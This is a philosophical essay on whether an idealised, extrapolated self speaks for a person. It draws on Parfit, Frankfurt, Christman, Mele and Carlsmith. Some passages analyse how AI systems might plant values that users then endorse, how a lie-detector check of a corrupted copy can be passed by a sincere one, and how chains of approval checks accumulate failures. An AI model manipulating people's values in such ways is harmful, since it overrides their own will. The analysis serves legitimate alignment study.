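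By hypothesis, Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced him. But Lena was just as glad of the value a technician had planted in her. Joe therefore needs some other way to tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious that Joe cannot see or has turned into an alien.

If a machine's programmers had written "maximise paperclips" in a known part of its design, they might be able to make it cleverer and then confirm that the goal was still there. Human values are mixed up with beliefs, habits and moods rather than stored in one known place, and they often conflict. An idealizing subjectivist hopes that extrapolation will sort this out, and so cannot hold Joe's values fixed while his mind grows. On that view, Joe's values are whatever values galaxy Joe ends up with.

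Somebody could also start from a dog and build a mind the size of a galaxy. Few owners wondering whether to put down an old dog would think that mind's opinion settled what the dog wanted. A defender of extrapolation has to explain why people are different. One good answer is that people, unlike dogs, already wonder what they would think if they knew more. That gives Joe a reason to consult a wiser Joe, but he probably hopes for advice he could at least begin to follow. Sobel himself mentions the common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealised agent would want.

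### Someone who does not want to know

A person can also lose something important in an extrapolation that doesn't require a superhuman mind. *Extrapolating an Obscurantist's Volition*, an online post, considers an obscurantist, someone who is proud of their ignorance and opposes the spread of certain knowledge, even to themselves. Under Yudkowsky's formula, the extrapolator asks what this person would want if they knew more. According to the post, probably not much of the obscurantist would be left after this extrapolation.

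A man who would rather not find out whether he carries the gene for an incurable disease poses no great problem, because the extrapolator can use the information without telling him. Someone who wants to act as if they did not know poses a harder one, because any decision that uses the information goes against that wish.

One reply to the post imagines a woman with cancer who believes that nobody can ever know whether homoeopathy works, and who concludes that she must treat its chance of success as 50%. Its actual chance is 0.1%, the same as doing nothing, while conventional treatment has a 10% chance. She wants to live, so correcting her belief seems to lead her to conventional treatment. But she may also want, as a matter of principle, to decide as if the chance were 50%, and people have often died for their principles. If an extrapolator treats the principle as a mistake about how to survive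 and removes it, the woman it saves no longer holds that principle. The actual woman may not regard this as a rescue if the principle is part of who she is.

Another participant compares the obscurantist to a mercenary who loses his money. The mercenary is unhappy but still a mercenary, and an obscurantist who learns an unwelcome fact is still an obscurantist. This is a fair answer about learning the fact, but the idealised self must also let the fact guide what it wants, and the obscurantist objects to that.

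Yudkowsky's formula gives the obscurantist some protection, because it calls for extrapolation "as we wish that extrapolated". One participant concludes that a person who does not want their desires to change in any way has no extrapolated volition. That keeps the extrapolator from replacing anyone against their will, but it means the procedure yields no result for such a person. It also lets the actual self veto the entire procedure, which is odd, because the procedure was supposed to correct that self's errors.

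### One person, two idealised selves

The doubt about identity has so far depended on how large the changes are, but another argument works even if they are small. Suppose an extrapolator improves a woman called Mara by two slightly different procedures. Mara-1 studies economics and then history, while Mara-2 studies history first. Both procedures use the same facts and seem equally reasonable, but Mara-1 ends up caring most about prosperity and Mara-2 about keeping old communities together. One such case is enough for the argument, though how often this would happen is an empirical question.

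Identity is transitive, so if Mara = Mara-1 and Mara = Mara-2, then Mara-1 = Mara-2. But Mara-1 and Mara-2 want different things and could argue about them, so they are two people, and Mara cannot be identical with both. Each has an equal claim to be Mara, so there is no reason to say that she is one and not the other, and it seems to follow that she is neither.

This argument has a gap. Mara might have become a lawyer or a nurse, and either would have been Mara. Both can be her because they belong to alternative ways her life could have gone and never exist together. The same is true of Mara-1 and Mara-2 if they are only predictions of what she would have been like. The argument is strongest when the extrapolator actually creates both, for example by giving them seats in a parliament, because at most one member of that parliament could be Mara.

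But a nurse who learned what she would have wanted if she had become a lawyer would hardly feel obliged to act on it, even though the lawyer would have been her. If Mara-1 is Mara only in that sense, it is unclear why Mara should defer to her.

Robert Nozick addresses cases of branching in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) by arguing that a later person is the same as an earlier one only if they are the earlier person's closest continuer. They must grow out of the earlier person and resemble them closely enough, and do so more closely than any rival. If two candidates tie, neither is the closest continuer, so Mara is neither of the two women. But if the extrapolator had run only the first procedure, Mara-1 would have had no rival and would have been Mara. An extrapolator could then ensure its result was the original person just by stopping after one run, which seems too easy.

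### What Parfit puts in place of identity

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that identity is not what matters. As Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, explains, Parfit looks instead at direct psychological connections, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or desire. Connectedness is a matter of degree, since there can be more or fewer of these connections. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so it can link two people who have few direct connections. Parfit calls connectedness and continuity together relation R. Personal identity is then relation R plus uniqueness:

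PI = R + U

Mara-1 and Mara-2 can each have relation R to Mara. Branching removes only uniqueness, which Parfit thinks usually doesn't matter in itself.

On this account, whether an idealised self is still the person is a matter of degree. The Fred who knows where the diamond is keeps almost all his connections to the present Fred. The Fred who has spent years learning to program keeps fewer, and galaxy Joe may have hardly any to Joe, even if an unbroken chain leads back to him. Velleman notes in *Persons in Prospect* that Parfit gives extra weight to features that are distinctive of a person or that the person values in himself. This helps with the Fred who wants to kill Steve, because losing a hatred he disowns would then weaken his connection to his present self less than losing his hope of outgrowing it.

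Parfit also describes a case that resembles extrapolation quite closely. A machine scans his body and builds an exact copy on Mars, but the scan damages his heart, so he has only days to live. He talks by videophone to his Replica, who promises to look after his family and finish his book. Parfit holds that having the Replica live on after him is about as good as ordinary survival. But he says it would not be nearly as good if the Replica had already lived a separate life for forty years. An idealised self that had reflected for a thousand simulated years would be much further from the person than that Replica.

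Velleman thinks even the recent Replica lacks what matters. Parfit can remember his childhood from the inside because his memories are traces of the child's experiences. No such traces pass between Parfit and his Replica once they separate, so neither can be the "I" in the other's thoughts. Mara and Mara-1 would be in the same position. Mara-1 would remember Mara's childhood as her own, but when Mara read the extrapolator's report the next morning, she could learn about Mara-1 only as she might learn about anyone else.

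Relation R also gives a defender of extrapolation limited support. Parfit uses it to say when it is reasonable to care about a future self, but someone can care a great deal about the person they will be at eighty without deferring to that person's preferences. His preferred claim is only that people may care less when the relation is weaker, not that they must. He also thinks that weaker connectedness reduces a person's obligation to keep past commitments. If a weakly connected past self loses some authority over the present person, a weakly connected idealised self presumably has little to begin with.

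Christine Korsgaard replies to Parfit that people have practical reasons to treat themselves as one agent over time, whatever the metaphysics, because friendships and careers take years and plans need someone to carry them out. Anomaly answers that these reasons unite a person only while the projects last. They would not unite Mara with Mara-1 at all, since Mara-1 will never carry out any of Mara's plans.

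### Whether the adviser has to be me

The main reply is that it doesn't matter if the idealised self is someone else. On Railton's account the idealised self is an adviser, and an adviser need not be me to know what is good for me. The squash player's coach could give good advice without being the player, and galaxy Joe, who knows everything about Joe, should likewise be able to advise him.

This view answers the branching argument. Mara-1 and Mara-2 can both advise Mara, as two doctors can, and if they disagree, she has two expert opinions. Sobel's worries about the judge also become worries about accuracy. Gwern reports that Campbell expects different idealised judges to agree in the end about which lives are better. If they would, it hardly matters which one Mara consults.

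However, the adviser has to want what is good for the person as well as know what it is. Ordinary self-concern could supply that motive if the idealised self were still her. If it is someone else, the concern has to come from another source, and somebody has to decide what the adviser should count as good for her.

In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that an informed self, acting as an adviser, cannot want the actual person to want something that it would be irrational for that person to want. The person must have some rational way to acquire the new desire, so the adviser can recommend only what it can support with information it could reliably convey. On this view, galaxy Joe could not reasonably want Joe to long for the patterns of light. The limit means that the person could rationally come to share the desires the adviser recommends, but it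 excludes most of what only a vastly enlarged mind could know.

A perfect adviser's advice would still not be the person's own will, just as the coach's advice was not the squash player's own opinion. *Extrapolating an Obscurantist's Volition* mentions a leading decision theorist whose greatest concern about such theories was that the desires stop being the individual's and become the adviser's. Yudkowsky said that box B was what Fred really wanted, which is a stronger claim than saying that Fred would be well advised to choose it.

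Philosophers who tie a person's good to their desires have usually hoped to keep this connection. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, shares Railton's worry about alienation. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* expresses a similar intuition that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be "completely alien" to the person's own.

Sarch (2010) rejects the requirement that something can be good for people only if they are capable of caring about it. He examines five arguments Rosati gives for it and finds that none succeeds. If he is right, the tactless woman's adviser may be correct that tact would be good for her, even though she could never care about it. That would answer Rosati's objection to the adviser as a judge of the woman's good, but nobody could call tact her own will if she was incapable of wanting it.

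## The view that ownership depends on how the values were reached

Tomas and Lena both care about hens and differ only in how they came to care. Many philosophers think this difference decides whether the value is really theirs. If these philosophers are right, an extrapolator has to examine how a person would become their idealised self, as well as the idealised self. Much of the argument for this view is a reply to Harry Frankfurt, who thought it made no difference how a person came to have their values.

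### Wanting to want

In 1971 Frankfurt proposed that people differ from other creatures in the structure of their wills. Many animals want to do things, but people also want to have some desires and to be rid of others. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, gives the example of someone who wants to exercise, also wants to relax, and wants the desire to exercise to be the one that moves them. The desires to exercise and to relax are first-order, because they are desires to do something. The desire about which of them should move the person is second-order. Frankfurt identifies a person's will with whichever first-order desire actually moves them to act.

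*Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) explains the view with two drug addicts whose cravings are so strong that they will take the drug whatever they think about it. The willing addict is glad of his craving and wants it to move him. He couldn't resist it if he tried, but he has made it his own by endorsing it. The unwilling addict wishes she were free of her craving, which moves her much as an outside force would.

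Yudkowsky's formula does not explain why Fred's hope of hating nobody should take priority over his hatred of Steve. Frankfurt's account offers a reason, which is that the hope is Fred's own judgment of the hatred. If Fred sides with the hope, his hatred is roughly like the unwilling addict's craving, and an extrapolator that removed it would be taking Fred's side.

But the hope is also a desire, and somebody could have planted it. Suppose a cult taught Fred to be ashamed of loving his family, and he now longs to stop. That longing is a second-order desire, so on Frankfurt's account his love would be the alien element. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, concludes that appealing to higher-level desires can never guarantee that a choice is the person's own, because indoctrination may have produced those desires too. Fred could ask whether he wants to have his longing, but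 the same doubt would arise about his answer. Frankfurt tried to stop this regress by saying that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. But this only describes how firmly the person is committed, and a cult can produce very firm commitments.

### Christman's test

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman looks at how a desire was formed to decide whether it is the person's own. He accepts that nobody is "self-made" and that everyone's values come from many influences, but he wants a way to tell which of those values deserve the weight that moral and political theories give them. He rejects the idea that a person's desires are their own if they all fit together, because a manipulator could produce desires that fit together perfectly, and severe enough conditioning could even produce a coherent life.

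Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions of Christman's test. First, the person must not have resisted the desire's development while attending to it or, if they paid no attention, would not have resisted had they done so. Second, the lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman sets a low standard of rationality, requiring only that a person's beliefs do not openly contradict each other and that their preferences are not circular.

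Tomas passes the test easily because he knew what he was doing when he read about the cages and did not want to stop. Lena was asleep, so the test depends on whether she would have resisted if she could have watched the technician at work. Most people would have. If the technician had first made her docile, her consent would not count under the second condition.

Christman does not rule out any method in advance. He argues that, for any process someone might call subversive, he can imagine a person who would freely want her choices formed that way. If Lena had thought it over and hired the technician herself, her concern for hens might be her own. This helps defenders of extrapolation, because it allows any procedure, however strange, that the person would accept with a clear head.

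Alfred Mele objected that a person can acquire a desire in the right way and later fail to govern herself in keeping it. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) retells Mele's case of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides, after careful reflection, to become addicted to heroin to study the experience directly. She later realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and tries to get rid of the craving, but she can't. Because the craving developed exactly as she intended, it passes Christman's test and always will, even though Alice is now its victim. Mele proposed that a person governs herself in keeping a desire only if she is able to shed it or does not rationally judge that she should. An extrapolator that checked only where Alice's desires came from would conclude that she wants heroin.

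Christman later changed his test so that a desire is a person's own only if she does not feel alienated from it when she reflects on it in light of how it arose. Weimer doubts that this can work, because the person's present psychology determines how she responds. If a manipulator has changed that psychology thoroughly enough, she can learn exactly how she came to have the desire and still not feel alienated from it.

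### Ann and Beth

Mele's best-known example, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), is about two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard and loves it. Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more to her. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he secretly has brainwashers erase the values that compete with her work and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and endorses her way of life just as sincerely.

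If ownership depends only on a person's present psychology, Ann and Beth own their values equally. Most people who hear the story think they don't, and the only difference between the two is in their pasts. Some philosophers suggest that there is also a present difference, because a brainwashed person can't critically examine what has happened to her. But Weimer points out that the brainwashers could leave Beth's ability to reflect intact. They have made the new values so central that she uses them to judge the rest of her life and seldom tests them against anything else.

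Mele's explanation is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her principles, leaving her practically unable to shed the values they gave her. Lena's technician also bypassed these capacities in her, but whether she could shed her concern for hens depends on how deeply he embedded it.

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, states a narrower condition, which concerns responsibility for actions. Under it, a person is not responsible for doing something if their long-standing values would have ruled out even wanting to do it, they were responsible for having those values, and manipulators then suddenly and radically reversed the values without consent. The new values must also leave the person unable to act otherwise, or able to do so only because of other values the manipulators supplied. Mele requires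 only that a responsible person lack this kind of history, not that they have a good one, because he can imagine beings with no history. One example is a "minuteling", a cloned body that receives a copy of a real person's psychology, including apparent memories, and lives for one minute. He takes no position on whether minutelings are responsible for their decisions.

A simulated idealised self would be rather like a minuteling with more time, because it would begin with copied memories of things it had never done. If people owned only the values they had reached through their own past actions, an extrapolator would have to let the simulation live through the whole course of reflection, and might still have to explain why the copied part of the simulation's past counted. If ownership requires only the absence of a wrong history, the extrapolator could calculate the end of the reflection directly,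 provided that it had not overwritten anything on the way. Mele's 2025 condition would then apply to very few cases, because it covers only sudden and radical reversals. It would not apply to an extrapolator that brought about the same reversal over several years.

### Frankfurt's reply

Frankfurt never conceded that ownership depends on how a person came to have his values. In a passage that Mele quotes, he writes that if someone is wholeheartedly behind what he does, "it really does not matter how he got that way". He adds that a person's desires are genuinely his own only if they are reasonably well integrated with the rest of his psychology.

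The usual defence of this position is that everybody's values have outside causes. Cyr develops it from a short story by Greg Egan, whose narrator, Mark, loses the ability to feel pleasure after treatment for a brain tumour. Surgeons restore it with an artificial network based on the brains of four thousand dead men. At first Mark likes almost everything, but he learns to adjust his tastes directly and chooses to fall in love with a woman called Julia. She leaves him because she does not want a relationship with four thousand dead men. Mark decides that he is not so unusual, since evolution, parents and chance gave everyone else their starting point. Cyr agrees, because no child controls the character it begins with. If people could act freely only from a character they had controlled, nobody could begin to act freely.

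This argument is strong against anyone who thinks people must create their own values from scratch, but weaker against Mele, who requires only that nobody has overwritten them. Cyr is right that outside causes are everywhere, but the dean also destroyed a considered view of the good life that Beth had refined for years. A small child has no such view for its parents to bypass.

Talbert defends Frankfurt in another way. He considers a different Beth, from another of Mele's stories, whose manipulators turn her into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert thinks it is reasonable to blame her if she then hurts someone out of malice, because blame is a response to the ill will that people show towards others, and her ill will is real however she acquired it.

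Talbert may well be right about blame, but an extrapolator needs to know whether the person at the end of the procedure speaks for the person at the beginning. She might fully own her values and still not do so. Suppose that Beth, still kind the night before the manipulation, had asked someone to work out what she would want after further reflection. A report that she would want to hurt people, because a team of psychologists was about to make her want it, would be an accurate forecast, but she would learn nothing from it about her own will that night. Frankfurt's account is about whether a person and her desires fit together at a single time, whereas extrapolation needs a connection between two times, and history is the obvious place to look for it.

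### The novel and the bliss machine

An extrapolation would probably involve reading, argument and new experiences more often than overnight brainwashing. When values change through these more ordinary influences, it is harder to judge whether the person reached them in an acceptable way. The philosopher who imagined galaxy Joe offers two examples. The first is a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that she would become an egoist if she read it. She might see the book as brainwashing or as showing her a more compelling way to live, and after reading it she would certainly take the second view.

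The second example is a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it tend to decide that being in the machine is the highest good, because it produces such strong reward signals. Travel, good food and romantic love also work through reward, but less powerfully. Someone who now cares about many things besides pleasure would come out caring mostly about the machine. She might be addicted, even if she was glad to be, or she might have discovered how good the experience really was.

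Extrapolating what a person would want with "full information" requires deciding whether that information includes the novel and an afternoon in the machine. Christman's test does not settle this, because its result depends on how much of the process the reader considers. If she considers the novel page by page, she follows each thought, finds it convincing and has no reason to resist, but if she considers the whole process, which turns an altruist into an egoist, she resists before she opens the book. Mele's idea of bypassing does not help with the novel either, because the novel works through her ability to assess her values. The machine looks more like a case of bypassing, although falling in love also looks like one.

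Another test is whether the same kind of stimulus could have instilled any belief or value. If a fiery orator could persuade his audience of anything, his success with one message gives them little reason to trust it. Flashing pixels that could make people believe whatever their designer chose would be suspect for the same reason. This test clearly distinguishes Tomas from Lena. The technician could have made Lena love cages as easily as he made her hate them, but an accurate account of the cages could hardly have made Tomas want more of them.

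The same philosopher recognizes that the test can wrongly reject some values and wrongly accept others. People become attached to their hometown and family, and most would have become just as attached to a different town or family. If a change were suspect whenever the process behind it could have instilled something else, a man's love for his mother would be suspect. The test can also miss ideas that take people over because of their content. Nobody would expect the novel to have the same effect if it promoted a passion for gardening instead of egoism, so it passes the test, even though it is the kind of case that made a test necessary.

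A mother's love also shows why the test appealed to people. In matters of fact, a method that could convince someone of anything is bad because its results don't depend on the truth. An idealizing subjectivist recognises no independent truth about value, and so needs some other reason to distrust the orator. The most natural reason is that the orator is giving people aims of his own that they did not have. That reason concerns where the values came from, and it doesn't settle the case of the novel, since the altruist may already have had some selfishness that the book built on.

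### Why approval afterwards proves little

The idealised self's approval is a poor test of whether the process that shaped her values misled her. After reading the novel, the woman can look back with more knowledge than she had before, but her approval, like Lena's, would rest on the value she had just acquired. Someone who has come to value a thing will usually be glad of whatever led her to promote it, and this is true of almost any process and almost any value. Someone brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible would probably approve of the brainwashing.

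So a person's approval of how she got her values is poor evidence that they are her own, even when it is sincere and well informed. Suppose that 95% of people with planted values approve of how they got them, and that 95% of people who reached new values by honest reflection do too. An observer who learned that someone approves would be no better able to judge which group she belonged to. A skilled manipulator might even produce a higher rate of approval than honest reflection, which often leaves people with regrets. Experiments can test how readily people notice a planted attitude, but they cannot make a person's approval independent of the values she uses to give it.

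One suggestion for making risky reflection safer has the same weakness. A supervisor would send several copies of a person into a locked room to pursue a dangerous line of thought, then ask each copy, under a lie detector, whether it had come across an idea that corrupts people's values. The supervisor would read their conclusion only if every copy said no and passed the test. This would catch a copy that knew it had been corrupted and lied about it, but a copy that had become a sincere egoist would report a valuable insight and pass.

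The extrapolator could instead ask the earlier self, who has no planted value to defend. That would protect the altruist from the novel, but it would also protect a slave owner who refuses to read a former slave's memoir because he suspects it would change him. He may be refusing because he already has the sympathy that the memoir would awaken, so his refusal doesn't show that the change would come from outside him.

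### Limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) give a formal account of how machines should influence people's values. They want to govern how AI systems affect real people over time, not to extrapolate anyone's volition, but they face the same problem. In their model, a person's preferences change as the person and the system interact. The system is meant to improve the person's well-being, subject to five constraints on how it may change those preferences.

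One constraint is reflective endorsement. Kanwal and Tran write τ for the whole course of the interaction and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end of it. They require that

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D is how dissatisfied the person is on looking back and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. Because the final preferences do the judging, a system that planted a value and left the person delighted with it would score very well. The convert to egoism would satisfy this constraint, as would Beth after the dean's intervention.

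It is unclear whether the other four constraints would stop such a system. Inner coherence limits the conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and deeper values. Beth's brainwashers would do well on this constraint, at least once they had finished, because they removed everything that competed with her work. Epistemic integrity forbids the system from making the beliefs that shape a person's preferences less factually accurate on average. Kanwal and Tran expressly exclude moral disagreement from this constraint, and the novel contains no falsehoods. Under empowerment, the system should keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. This resembles Mele's concern with whether a value can be shed, and it would count against a machine that left its users unable to care about anything else. However, an egoist may be able to become an altruist again but not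 want to.

Bounded influence is the constraint most likely to help. It requires the system to compare the person's expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, and it limits both the gap at each moment and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. Kanwal and Tran describe the first limit as one on the speed of change, but their formula is stricter because it limits the distance from the baseline at each moment. Someone who moved away by one point a day would, after a hundred days, break any limit below a hundred points.

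This constraint would stop a system from turning an altruist into an egoist, however slowly, if she would otherwise have remained an altruist. It would also stop a system from showing Tomas the cages, if coming to care about hens changed him as much. It limits how much a person changes, but Tomas and Lena differ in how they changed. It would also allow a system to plant a value if the change were small enough. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large effects. If a system had an even chance of pushing someone far towards egoism or equally far towards self-sacrifice, the average might not move at all.

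The designers' choice of baseline also matters a great deal. If the altruist would probably have found the novel in a library anyway, a system that recommends it has hardly influenced her. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a teaching system could use a human tutor as its baseline, and concede that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline for a person already on a harmful course, such as addiction. They acknowledge that their constraints are only one possible set, and that someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements.

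They also report a stricter alternative from Carroll and colleagues, which would require the system to do at least as well as doing nothing by the standards of every set of preferences in the model. The system could then overrule neither the altruist nor the egoist she might become. Kanwal and Tran think such a system would often do nothing.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from the flourishing that goes with a commitment that is informed, reflectively endorsed and open to revision. These conditions are sensible and exclude the crude cases. But someone could read the novel, understand exactly how it had changed her, endorse the result and remain willing to hear arguments against it. Her egoism would then meet all three conditions even though the novel had induced it.

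### Small steps

Another proposal is that the extrapolator should improve the person in small steps, with each self approving the next step in advance. This avoids the main problem with self-endorsement, because the self who gives permission does not yet have the value in question. Lena would have refused the technician, and the altruist would have refused to become an egoist in a single step. The proposal also fits how people trust their future selves. An exhausted person may reasonably leave a decision to their rested self, who may then decide to consult an expert.

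The proposal's author expected it to be most useful for the first few steps, which deal with the most obvious and urgent faults, and thought that even the simplest step involved a judgment about values.

Longer chains can fail even if every self judges its own step correctly. Suppose that Ruth gives strangers' interests 100% of the weight she gives her own. At each step, she hears a reasonable consideration for caring slightly less about strangers, and the weight falls by one percentage point. At every stage, Ruth would accept a fall of one point from her current weight, but not a fall of more than twenty. After a hundred steps, she gives strangers no weight and has become the egoist that the novel would have made her. The first Ruth would have refused the 21st step, but each step required the agreement only of the Ruth who was about to take it.

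The extrapolator could keep asking the first Ruth, and stop when she objects. This prevents the drift, but it also limits her to changes her present self can understand and accept. Someone brought up to think slavery natural might also come to hate it through a hundred small steps, and his first self might have refused the 21st. That refusal shows that the total change is large. Whether his final values are still his own depends on what happened at each step, so the extrapolator must still tell insight from planting within each small step, where the difference is harder to see.

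Checks can also simply go wrong. Suppose that each one has a 99% chance of catching a planted value if there is one to catch, that every step carries such a risk, and that the checks succeed or fail independently. The chance that all hundred succeed is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

so there is a 63% chance that at least one planted value gets through. To be 95% sure of the whole chain, the extrapolator would need each check to be about 99.95% reliable. Smaller steps do not necessarily help. If halving the size of the steps also halved the chance of error at each one, there would be twice as many steps, and the chance of getting through them all would still be about 37%.

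Real checks would probably not be independent. If one weakness caused most of the failures, the chance of a run with no failures could be well above 37%, but the runs that did fail would tend to fail repeatedly. Later checks are also less likely to catch an earlier mistake here than in many other kinds of work, because the later selves may approve of it. If a planted value gets through at step 40, a self who already holds that value will carry out each of the remaining sixty checks.

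## The view that a person's values are made and not found

A check can catch a planted value only if the person's own values are settled enough to tell the two apart. Some philosophers doubt that they are, because they think people's wants are too unfinished to contain a will that a better-informed self could simply report. In their view, people make their values partly by deciding what to care about, and they also have to decide which of their possible idealised selves to follow.

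Joe Carlsmith, who imagined galaxy Joe, came to this view despite his sympathy for idealizing subjectivism. His doubts grew when he asked how anyone could choose the extrapolation procedure. He considers justifying a procedure without appealing to the person's attitudes, by what the person favours now, or by what an idealized version of the person would favour, and he finds serious problems with all three.

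### Justifying a procedure without asking the person

Extrapolating a person's preferences can require a value judgment even when the person has full information. Information is enough for Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and does not know that it is a robot with no feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. Denny knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would give the money away. Denny isn't missing any facts, so anyone who extrapolates his preferences by making him picture the lives has judged that vivid imagination should count. They could also have made him imagine an evening at the piano just as vividly.

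A better defence of full information is that someone who knew everything could not put off a decision to wait for more information. If there are no independent truths about value, he would have nothing left to learn, and the rest would be up to him. But this defence implies that information leaves something undecided. On the view associated with David Hume, facts alone, even a complete set of them, cannot determine what anyone should want for its own sake. A woman torn between her career and her home village might still be torn after learning everything about both.

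A procedure could include rules for resolving such conflicts, but somebody would have to choose them. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it is fine to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and he sees no moral difference between the cases. He has to give up one of these three beliefs, and his choice depends on how he weighs a simple theory against common sense. One suggestion is that he should reason about value as physicists reason about physics, where they can test which habits of thought work. But if physicists favour simple theories because the truth in physics is often simple, that gives Giovanni no reason to favour simplicity where there is no truth to find. The same problem affects any rule that people should reflect without bias, since a bias is normally a tendency to miss the truth.

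### Letting the person's present views decide

If facts about the world don't determine which procedure to use, perhaps Giovanni's own preferences do. Yudkowsky takes this approach when he asks what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. But people can be as divided about procedures as about anything else. Telling them to use the procedure they favour is then like telling a committee that cannot agree on a voting rule to use the best one. Bob, asked to design a parliament of his possible selves, might choose one design in a good mood and another in a bad one. He would choose something in each situation, but it doesn't follow that he already has a single plan that an extrapolator only needs to finish.

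Even if Bob's views about procedure were stable, he could ask why they should outrank everything else he wants. The same question arose about Fred's hope of hating nobody.

People can also doubt a procedure they have approved. Suppose a woman favours a certain method of reflection, then learns that it would lead her to give up her closest friendships. She might conclude that the method is flawed rather than that she should end the friendships. Other people would happily choose a method that fixed their beliefs early and left them permanently ignorant. If we reject their choice because they would choose differently if they knew more, we let an idealised self decide for them.

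### Letting the idealised self decide

An idealised self cannot choose the procedure for idealising the person, because somebody must settle that procedure before the idealised self can exist. Looking for a procedure that the resulting self would approve does not help, since Lena's approval of the technician showed that such approval proves little.

The extrapolator could instead check every step. Suppose that what is good for Joe is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, and that they may take a step only if ten more copies would endorse it after thinking about it for another thousand years. Joe can ask why the process shouldn't use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checking. In practice everyone has to stop somewhere, and Joe could sensibly rely on a process that was merely better than his own unaided judgment. But an idealizing subjectivist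 wants the result to determine what is good for Joe, and it is hard to see why it should if a longer process would have reached a different result.

None of this would matter much if every sensible procedure led to the same values. Even partial agreement would be useful. Joe's idealised selves may disagree about the patterns of light, but probably none of them would want him to spend his life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake.

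Following an extrapolation makes more sense for people who don't yet know what they care about than for people with firm convictions. Somebody might argue that it is a safe bet for everyone. If the procedures converge, people who ignore them miss out, and if they don't, no result is better than any other, so nobody loses by following one. But a woman who has spent twenty years campaigning against factory farms could lose a great deal if she had to abandon the cause because of a somewhat arbitrary procedure.

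### What is left for the person to do

Suppose Joe believes that he should do whatever he would do with full information, and somebody then gives him that information. When he asks what he should do, the answer is whatever he would do now. But he would try to do what he should, so the answer is circular. He can settle the question only by making a decision.

The philosopher concludes that some choices create a standard instead of following one, and that people have to make such choices throughout their reflection, even before they know all the facts. A friend of his was distressed that the friend's own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The philosopher thinks the friend is free to reject that self. Even if the friend would become a villain under certain conditions, he still has to decide how to respond to that fact.

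Extrapolation is still useful on this view, because people can be wrong about the means to what they already value, as Fred was about the boxes. They can also treat hypothetical selves as advisers and trust them to different degrees. The philosopher sometimes consults an imaginary ghost of himself. The ghost can travel anywhere in space and time and see what his actions do to other people, but it is not much cleverer than he is. If it said "don't", he would be inclined to listen. If it founded a civilisation that grew steadily stranger, he would trust it less. Eventually he would have to decide for himself whether its values still counted as good for him, because there would be nothing left to discover.

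He admits that he has not fully worked this out, and his objections are stronger than his alternative. They show that it is hard to find a procedure with final authority, but not that all of a person's values are unsettled, since some may be so firm that almost any reasonable procedure would lead to them.

### Greenie and her idealised selves

Sobel's worry that a person has too many idealised selves would remain even if everyone agreed on how to idealise people, and it can arise at a single age. Greenie, for example, wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation and close relationships, and she very strongly wants to protect the environment. With full information and coherent values, she might become a marine biologist in the far south, a conservationist, an investor in green technology in Brussels, or an eco-terrorist who finds purpose and friendship in blowing up power stations. Although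 the conservationist and the terrorist would both have developed from Greenie's own values, the terrorist would despise the conservationist's comfortable life, and the conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist's violence.

A subjectivist who excludes the terrorist because violence is wrong needs to show that this standard comes from Greenie's own values. Extra information does not necessarily narrow the field either. It removes the option of drinking from a glass that turns out to hold petrol instead of gin, but it can add options too. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit may have a reason to try one if they would love it.

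Greenie could follow the idealised self most like her present self, but the point of idealising was that her present self may be mistaken. Alternatively, her idealised selves could vote. Under one system, the Borda count, each voter ranks *n* options and gives *n* − 1 points to the best, *n* − 2 to the next, and so on down to zero. This would probably keep the terrorist from winning. However, Greenie could never do the count herself, and different selves might support the winning option for conflicting reasons. She could also learn the result and feel no inclination to act on it, although subjectivists wanted a person's reasons to be connected with what moves that person.

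A third solution is to let the actual Greenie choose which idealised self has authority. That self then acts as a trustee, using its own judgment about her interests instead of obeying her present wishes. She can choose freely among the candidates without being irrational, because they are all fully informed and coherent, even though she still has the ignorance and inconsistency that idealising was supposed to correct. People do something similar when they turn down an important job because they dislike the person they would have to become to succeed in it.

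This proposal gives Greenie less freedom than it seems to. Nobody can survey all their possible idealised selves, so her reasons depend on which one she *would* choose if she could. The Greenie who makes that choice is hypothetical and far better informed than the real one. An extrapolator might predict the hypothetical Greenie's choice and announce it before the actual Greenie had decided anything. The proposal also works only if that choice has a definite result, but the result might depend on what she has for breakfast, as Bob's did. Someone who thinks people make their values by choosing would say that the actual Greenie still has to decide whether to follow the trustee.

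### Economics without an inner rational agent

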